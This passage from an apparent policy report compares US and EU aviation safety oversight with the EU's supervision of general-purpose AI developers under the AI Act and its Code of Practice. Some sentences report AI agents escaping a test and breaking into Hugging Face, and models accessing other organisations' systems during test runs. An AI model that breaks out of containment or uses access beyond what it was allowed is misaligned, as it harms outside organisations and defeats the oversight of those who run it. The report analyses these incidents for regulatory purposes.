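Matthews reported that the risk had fallen by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. This figure was an estimate of what CAST's measures would have prevented, not a measured drop in crashes. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the records contain one crash that killed everyone on board and one that killed half, for a total of 1.5. Analysts judge that a new warning system would have removed 80% of the risk of the first crash and 20% of the risk of the second. The system would then eliminate 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, or 60% of the total. If airlines had fitted it to only half their aircraft, the figure would be 30%.

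The estimate depends heavily on the judgement of analysts who belonged to the partnership they were assessing. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives a higher figure, an 83% fall between 1998 and 2008, but attributes it to new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST.

Later data support the claim that flying became much safer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, with deaths equivalent to losing everyone on board 13.9 aircraft. That rate fell from 3.1 aircraft a year in the earlier period to about 0.6, or roughly 80% before allowing for changes in traffic. The number of accidents fell by only about half, from 5.5 a year to 2.8, but on average they killed a much smaller share of the people on board.

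None of these figures isolates CAST's contribution. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that five teams in the FAA's wider safety initiative had begun introducing measures, but only one had developed a way to evaluate them.

### Shared data and protected reports

CAST at first relied mainly on past crashes, which may not predict future ones. About ten years after CAST was founded, the FAA and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which combines government records with data from airlines. In 2018, 46 scheduled airlines took part in ASIAS, and its data came from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline flights.

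Terrain warning systems are an example of how this helps. Pilots reported that the systems sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and some pilots had begun to take the alerts less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what triggered the false alerts, and CAST developed two measures to reduce them. Pilots then reported fewer false alerts.

Much of this information comes from staff who report their own mistakes. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, the FAA signs an agreement with an airline and usually with the staff union. A committee with a representative of each party reviews the reports. If the invented airline with the mountain route were American, a captain who had misjudged a tailwind and landed from an unstable approach could report it through the program. The committee would normally ask for more training rather than a penalty. A captain who had knowingly ignored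 the tailwind limit could not expect the same protection.

In 2017 an airline crew mistakenly landed on a taxiway and reported it through this programme. The FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the airport could remove a hazard that might have confused the next crew.

### What separates the partnership from enforcement

Because the FAA also punishes airlines, they need some assurance before they share their data. Within CAST, nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. US law also lets the FAA withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public, even when it is requested under freedom of information law.

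The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed such protection for a new umbrella body that brings CAST together with similar teams for helicopters, private flying and drones. The protection would not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or intentional breaches of the rules. The FAA could still use anonymised information to explain why it needed to change a regulation. Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*, written after a meeting in March 2026, describes the final form of the protection as undecided.

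Partnership and enforcement are not completely separate. An airline can decline a CAST measure, but FAA inspectors check whether the airline has considered the risks that CAST identified in its SMS. If it has not, they may inspect it more often. This seems a sensible compromise, because the airline has to consider the risks but can choose its own solution.

### How the Code of Practice was written

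The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code from autumn 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, along with member states and international observers. Independent chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

The chairs published the first draft of the Code in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft and 19 days on the third. These deadlines were probably harder for a small charity, which might have had one person to read the whole text, than for a large developer with a legal department. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline for the Code and about three weeks before the developers' duties began.

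The chairs also held separate workshops with the developers during the drafting, an opportunity most participants did not have. The Commission said this was because the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, objected in April 2025 that the workshops gave the developers privileged access.

Critics also point to the Code's treatment of large-scale discrimination, which the first draft included among the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and the final Code requires every signatory to assess only four specified risks, which do not include discrimination. These changes fit the critics' account but do not prove it. The drafters could have decided independently to focus on dangers specific to the most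 capable models, since much smaller systems can also discriminate.

### Is "co-drafted" a fair description?

The chairs decided what went into each draft of the Code, and the companies had no vote on it, so calling it co-drafted by regulators and industry, as some people do, is misleading about who wrote it. Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI rejected two of the three chapters. If the companies had controlled the drafting, they would probably have written something they could all sign.

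CAST fits the description much better. Its industry members help choose the measures, and the team acts by consensus, so a measure that airlines firmly oppose is unlikely to be adopted.

However, companies have more influence over how the Code works in practice than its authorship suggests. The independent experts wrote the general commitments, but each company writes the risk criteria that determine whether it can release a model.

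### Who signed

The table shows the position in September 2026, according to the European Commission.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
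| Publicly refused | Meta |

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, has signed the Code. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. This gives the companies some bargaining power, since the Office has to consider how many would leave if it made the commitments stricter. A company that left would still have to meet its duties under the Act.

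### The Signatory Taskforce

The signatories now discuss the Code with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* explains that members may discuss new research and comment on draft guidance, in addition to any public consultation. The Taskforce may consult outsiders. It must meet at least once a year, and the AI Office publishes a list of participants and short summaries that leave out commercial secrets.

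The group had met four times by July 2026. The third meeting dealt with forecasting when models will reach new levels of capability and with the risk of harmful manipulation. At the fourth, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how developers can assess a released model's risks using information about how people use it. The meeting also covered what developers must tell copyright holders about the software that collects training data from websites.

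The most important subject that day was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go further than its Framework would normally allow because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. For example, a developer's Framework might forbid releasing a model that gives novices real help in making a toxin. If a rival released such a model, the developer could argue that its own would add little danger because the public already had access to a similar one. If every company accepted this argument, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

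According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office emphasised that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code contains no such exception, but the Office appears to accept that one could exist, and it discussed the conditions with the companies that would benefit.

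A regulator has good reason to hold such discussions, because developers need to know how the Office reads the Code and the Office needs to hear how a rule works in practice. But outsiders cannot learn what counts as exceptional from a few sentences in a summary. The Office should publish interpretations like this one in full and invite comments before companies rely on them.

### The two partnerships compared

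| | CAST and ASIAS | Code of Practice and Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The FAA writes binding rules; CAST's members agree voluntary measures | Independent experts wrote the Code; each company writes its own risk criteria |
| Who shares data | Airlines contribute to a common programme | Each developer reports to the AI Office separately |
| Who may attend | Companies, unions, government agencies and safety organisations | Nearly 1,000 stakeholders joined the drafting; the Taskforce is for signatories, with outside views when it seeks them |
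| Is the partner also the enforcer? | Yes, but the FAA limits how it uses voluntary reports | Yes, the AI Office chairs the Taskforce and supervises its members |

The unions are the most useful participants that the Taskforce lacks. A pilots' union can tell the FAA that a procedure does not work even if the airline's managers think it does. Neither AI developers' staff nor the outside evaluators who test their models have a comparable role. The AI Office could invite both groups regularly, and ask companies to leave when an evaluator wants to describe problems with access.

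Sharing data would be harder in AI than in aviation. Airlines fly similar aircraft and rarely lose customers by telling a competitor about a false alarm, whereas a developer's test results may show competitors how far ahead it is. But incident reports would be a good place to start. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its test runs and found three cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems. If developers had to warn one another quickly about such failures, each could look for the same fault without waiting for a public scandal.

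Fear of punishment is the other obstacle. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents, the AI Office sent them formal questions, so another company might decide to disclose as little as the law allows. The Office could treat near misses more leniently when a developer reports them promptly and corrects them, with the same exceptions for recklessness and deliberate breaches as in aviation. It could not reasonably extend this leniency to an attack that harmed someone, which signatories have to report anyway.

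A body without enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses. NASA has done this for American aviation since 1976, removing names from pilots' reports before it shares them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could do the same for AI developers and send the AI Office anonymised warnings. But there are only about ten leading developers, so removing a company's name might not hide its identity. ENISA would probably have to combine several reports or delay releasing some details. It should still warn the other developers about an urgent danger, even if they could guess which company the report came from.

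## Can an authority oversee companies based in another country?

An authority can oversee a foreign company if that company needs access to its market or airspace. The EU does this with foreign airlines, but it leaves most of the oversight to each airline's home authority and checks whether that authority does its job. The European Commission cannot share the work like this for AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and it has no arrangement to rely on an authority in either country.

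### One responsible state for each airline

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind ICAO's rules, divides safety oversight between states. The state that issues an airline's operating certificate oversees the airline wherever it flies. The state that registers an aircraft is responsible for its airworthiness, but can transfer this task by agreement to the airline's home state. Other countries accept these certificates as long as the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

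Suppose the invented airline with the mountain route flies to 30 countries. Without this arrangement, 30 authorities might each send inspectors to the same hangar, and some might want different simulator training or a different tailwind limit. But if the home state neglects its oversight, all 30 countries are exposed. ICAO's audits help them detect such neglect, and the EU and the United States also make their own checks.

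### How the EU checks a foreign airline

Suppose the invented airline is based outside the EU and wants to fly to Vienna. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014*, it needs an authorisation from EASA and must apply at least 30 days before its flights start. It must send the certificate issued by its home country and meet ICAO's standards, including those on safety management.

Once EASA has all the documents, it has 30 days to complete its initial assessment, unless it decides it needs a closer look or an audit. That is too little time to repeat the home authority's work. EASA instead looks at accident records, ramp inspections and evidence of how well the home state oversees its airlines, including audit results. It cannot issue the authorisation if it finds major deficiencies in that oversight. The airline also can no longer offer extra precautions to make up for missing an ICAO standard.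 A later amendment set out to remove that option, according to a European Parliament summary.

The authorisation has no expiry date, but EASA reviews each airline at least every 24 months. It can extend this interval to 48 months only if, among other conditions, nothing suggests that the home authority is failing. EASA reports every finding to the home state. If EASA has verifiable evidence that the state cannot oversee the airline properly, it must limit or suspend the authorisation, even if the airline's own flights have given no cause for concern.

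EASA can also inspect the airline's facilities in its home country. The EU cannot force entry to facilities abroad, so the regulation makes access a condition of the authorisation. If an airline refuses access after a written request, it receives a level 1 finding, and EASA must then limit or suspend its flights to the EU. EU lawmakers could likewise have made access to a developer's offices in San Francisco a condition of selling its model in Europe, but the AI Act contains no such condition.

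### When a home authority fails

The EU can ban all of a country's airlines if that country's authority does not oversee them adequately. According to the Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026), the EU's Air Safety List has 154 banned airlines. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries where the Commission considers oversight inadequate, 22 come from Russia, and six are banned for their own serious safety deficiencies.

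In December 2024 the EU banned one Tanzanian airline, Air Tanzania, according to the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024). Six months later it banned every airline that Tanzania certifies. KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in November 2026 and applied regardless of an airline's size or reputation. A careful Tanzanian airline is therefore banned because of its regulator's faults, unless the Commission makes an exception, as it has for two Angolan companies.

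The FAA also rates countries, using ICAO's eight critical elements. In the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, Category 1 means a country's authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States can continue their current service under closer surveillance but cannot expand it. Those that do not yet fly there cannot start service with their own aircraft and crews.

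The Commission argues that scrutiny encourages countries to improve their oversight. Kyrgyzstan did improve, but its airlines left the list only in June 2026, 20 years after the ban began. Mexico regained Category 1 in just over two years. Before it did, the FAA sent experts several times to help, according to the agency's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). This help may explain part of the difference, but Mexico also had much more business with the United States to protect.

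The EU and the FAA sometimes disagree about another country's safety oversight. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Suriname in Category 1 in April 2025, but the EU banned all of Suriname's airlines that June. The FAA may have been relying on an older assessment. Either way, a country that trusts another state's oversight needs to keep the right to withdraw that trust.

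The same FAA ratings put China in Category 1. The United States therefore relies on the Chinese aviation authority to oversee Chinese airlines, although the two countries are rivals.

### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the relationship and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless their models carry systemic risk.

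Mätzler, whose firm does this work, writes that by August the AI Office expected providers to have appointed a representative. The representative gives the Office a contact in Europe, but it cannot replace a home authority because it works for the developer under contract and does not certify that a model is safe.

| | Foreign airline | Foreign AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight at home | The authority that certified the airline | No authority whose decisions the Commission relies on |
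| What it needs to enter the EU market | An EASA authorisation | A representative and the required documents, but no authorisation |
| What EU officials examine | The home certificate, the home state's record and evidence about the airline | The developer's documents and, if necessary, its model |
| Access to premises abroad | A condition of the authorisation | None |
| If the home authority is weak | EASA must act, and the Commission can ban all of the country's airlines | The developer's duties stay the same |

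Direct supervision has an advantage over the aviation method because a careful American developer is not penalized for weak US regulation, and a careless one cannot rely on a certificate from a friendly government. But EASA can build on the work of home authorities, while the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit have to examine every developer themselves.

### Questions for Chinese companies

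Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests for information, according to TVN24. She did not name them, and it is unclear whether the Commission asked them about safety, copyright, or both.

A Chinese developer might have difficulty answering the AI Office's requests for information even if it wanted to. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Chinese government decided that the law covered the AI Office, a developer could be fined in Europe for withholding test results and penalized in China for sending them.

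The Commission would also find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe, because EU countries enforce the Commission's fines within their own territory. OpenAI and Google have European customers and subsidiaries, but a developer that only publishes its model weights for anyone to download may have neither.

Open weights also make a market ban less effective. A company in Lyon can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own servers, and it will still have its copy if the Commission later orders the developer to withdraw the model. Regulators worry that some companies do not know they depend on such models. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) describes their concern about open-source software that relies heavily on Chinese AI.

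### Could the Commission rely on American oversight?

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The AI Office might still learn from the auditors' reports, and could demand them under Article 91 of the AI Act if it needed them to check compliance. But an aviation authority has the legal power to withdraw an airline's certificate, and the accord gives nobody a similar power over a developer.

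State laws are binding, but they do not fill this gap either. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state approves models before release. If a state required an independent audit, the AI Office could use the results as evidence, but the auditor would check compliance with that state's rules, so a developer could pass and still breach the AI Act.

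### What would withdrawing a model achieve?

The Commission's strongest threat is to take a model off the EU market. A Commission spokesperson said in September that it could do so in extreme cases and that it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. A complete withdrawal from the EU market would cost it about €11 million a day in revenue, which would match the maximum fine of €600 million after 55 days. Its European customers might also switch to a competitor permanently. Even a credible threat of withdrawal would give such a company a strong reason to cooperate.

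A ban would also hurt Europe. A passenger whose airline is on the Air Safety List can usually book another, but a business that has built its customer service on one model must adapt and retest its software before switching. It might switch to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and that the EU thinks it needs at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty". Until Europe has more leading models of its own, American companies may doubt that the Commission would ban several of theirs at once.

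These consequences are a reason to restrict a model before withdrawing it. The Commission could, for example, let customers keep the chatbot but block the features that let it act on other computers. It would have more difficulty copying a freeze like the FAA's Category 2, which leaves existing services running but stops new ones. The Commission's powers apply to particular models, so it would probably need separate grounds for blocking each new one.

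Withdrawal also protects people less well than an airline ban does. An aircraft has to fly into the EU to endanger the people there, and the EU can refuse it entry. A model running on a server in Texas can attack a European hospital's computers even if nobody in Europe can buy access to it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a ban on selling it would not have prevented the attack. For such dangers, the EU depends on what developers and governments elsewhere do before release.

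### The talks on a global agreement

In May 2024, 27 governments and the EU signed a statement in Seoul promising to work together on shared risk thresholds and compatible safety frameworks. The signatories listed in Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* include the United States but not China. In February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, backed a non-binding declaration in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. US Vice President JD Vance said his government would make sure the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States.

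The EU tried again to win support for global AI rules in autumn 2026. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, called for such rules at the United Nations in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will be more willing to agree. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time, and Virkkunen said the EU was also working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

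The optimism may be premature. A change in Congress makes binding national rules more likely, but it does not commit the government to a treaty. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president negotiates for the United States and can veto legislation.

EU ministers discussed the subject in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's Zoltán Tanács, whose government had already proposed placing inspectors inside AI companies, said the EU should take a common position and launch an international agreement. UA.News reports that France's Anne Le Hénanff wanted Europe to play an important part in shaping safety rules, while Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta stressed AI-made propaganda and autonomous weapons. Germany's Karsten Wildberger said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

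Canada has proposed a permanent international body for AI, the Technology Stability Board, and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support it.

### What mutual recognition would require

To rely on each other's oversight of AI, the EU and the United States would have to agree on several things that countries settled long ago for aviation.

Regulators in different countries would need common minimum standards, so that a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon meant much the same in the US as in the EU. Each developer would also need one responsible state. That state is easy to identify when a company builds and sells its own model, but harder when a Californian company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre and a French company then retrains it. One possible answer is to follow aviation, which divides responsibility between an airline's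 home state and the state where an aircraft is registered. A US federal regulator could oversee the Californian developer's safety framework, and the European Commission could oversee the changes made in France.

The responsible authority would need powers to test models and stop a release, and the other authority would need a way to check its work. Both would have to protect developers' secrets when sharing results. Each would also have to keep the right to act alone, as EASA does when it has evidence that a home state is failing.

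The main objection is that governments have more reason to protect their AI companies than their airlines. An unsafe airline embarrasses its home country and brings it little advantage, but a powerful AI model may have military uses. A government might overlook weak safeguards to keep its lead, or refuse to let foreigners see what a model can do. The United States can trust the Chinese aviation authority partly because poor oversight eventually shows up in accidents and inspections, whereas an AI developer's failures inside its own laboratory may stay hidden.

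Authorities could start by accepting one another's tests without accepting one another's approvals. At the earlier estimate of 100 working days of labour per evaluation, the AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and an American body would each spend about 33 days if they divided a model's tests equally. Each would also need to see the others' methods and repeat a sample of their tests. The AI Office would then have more evidence about each model, while the Commission kept its own power to restrict the model.
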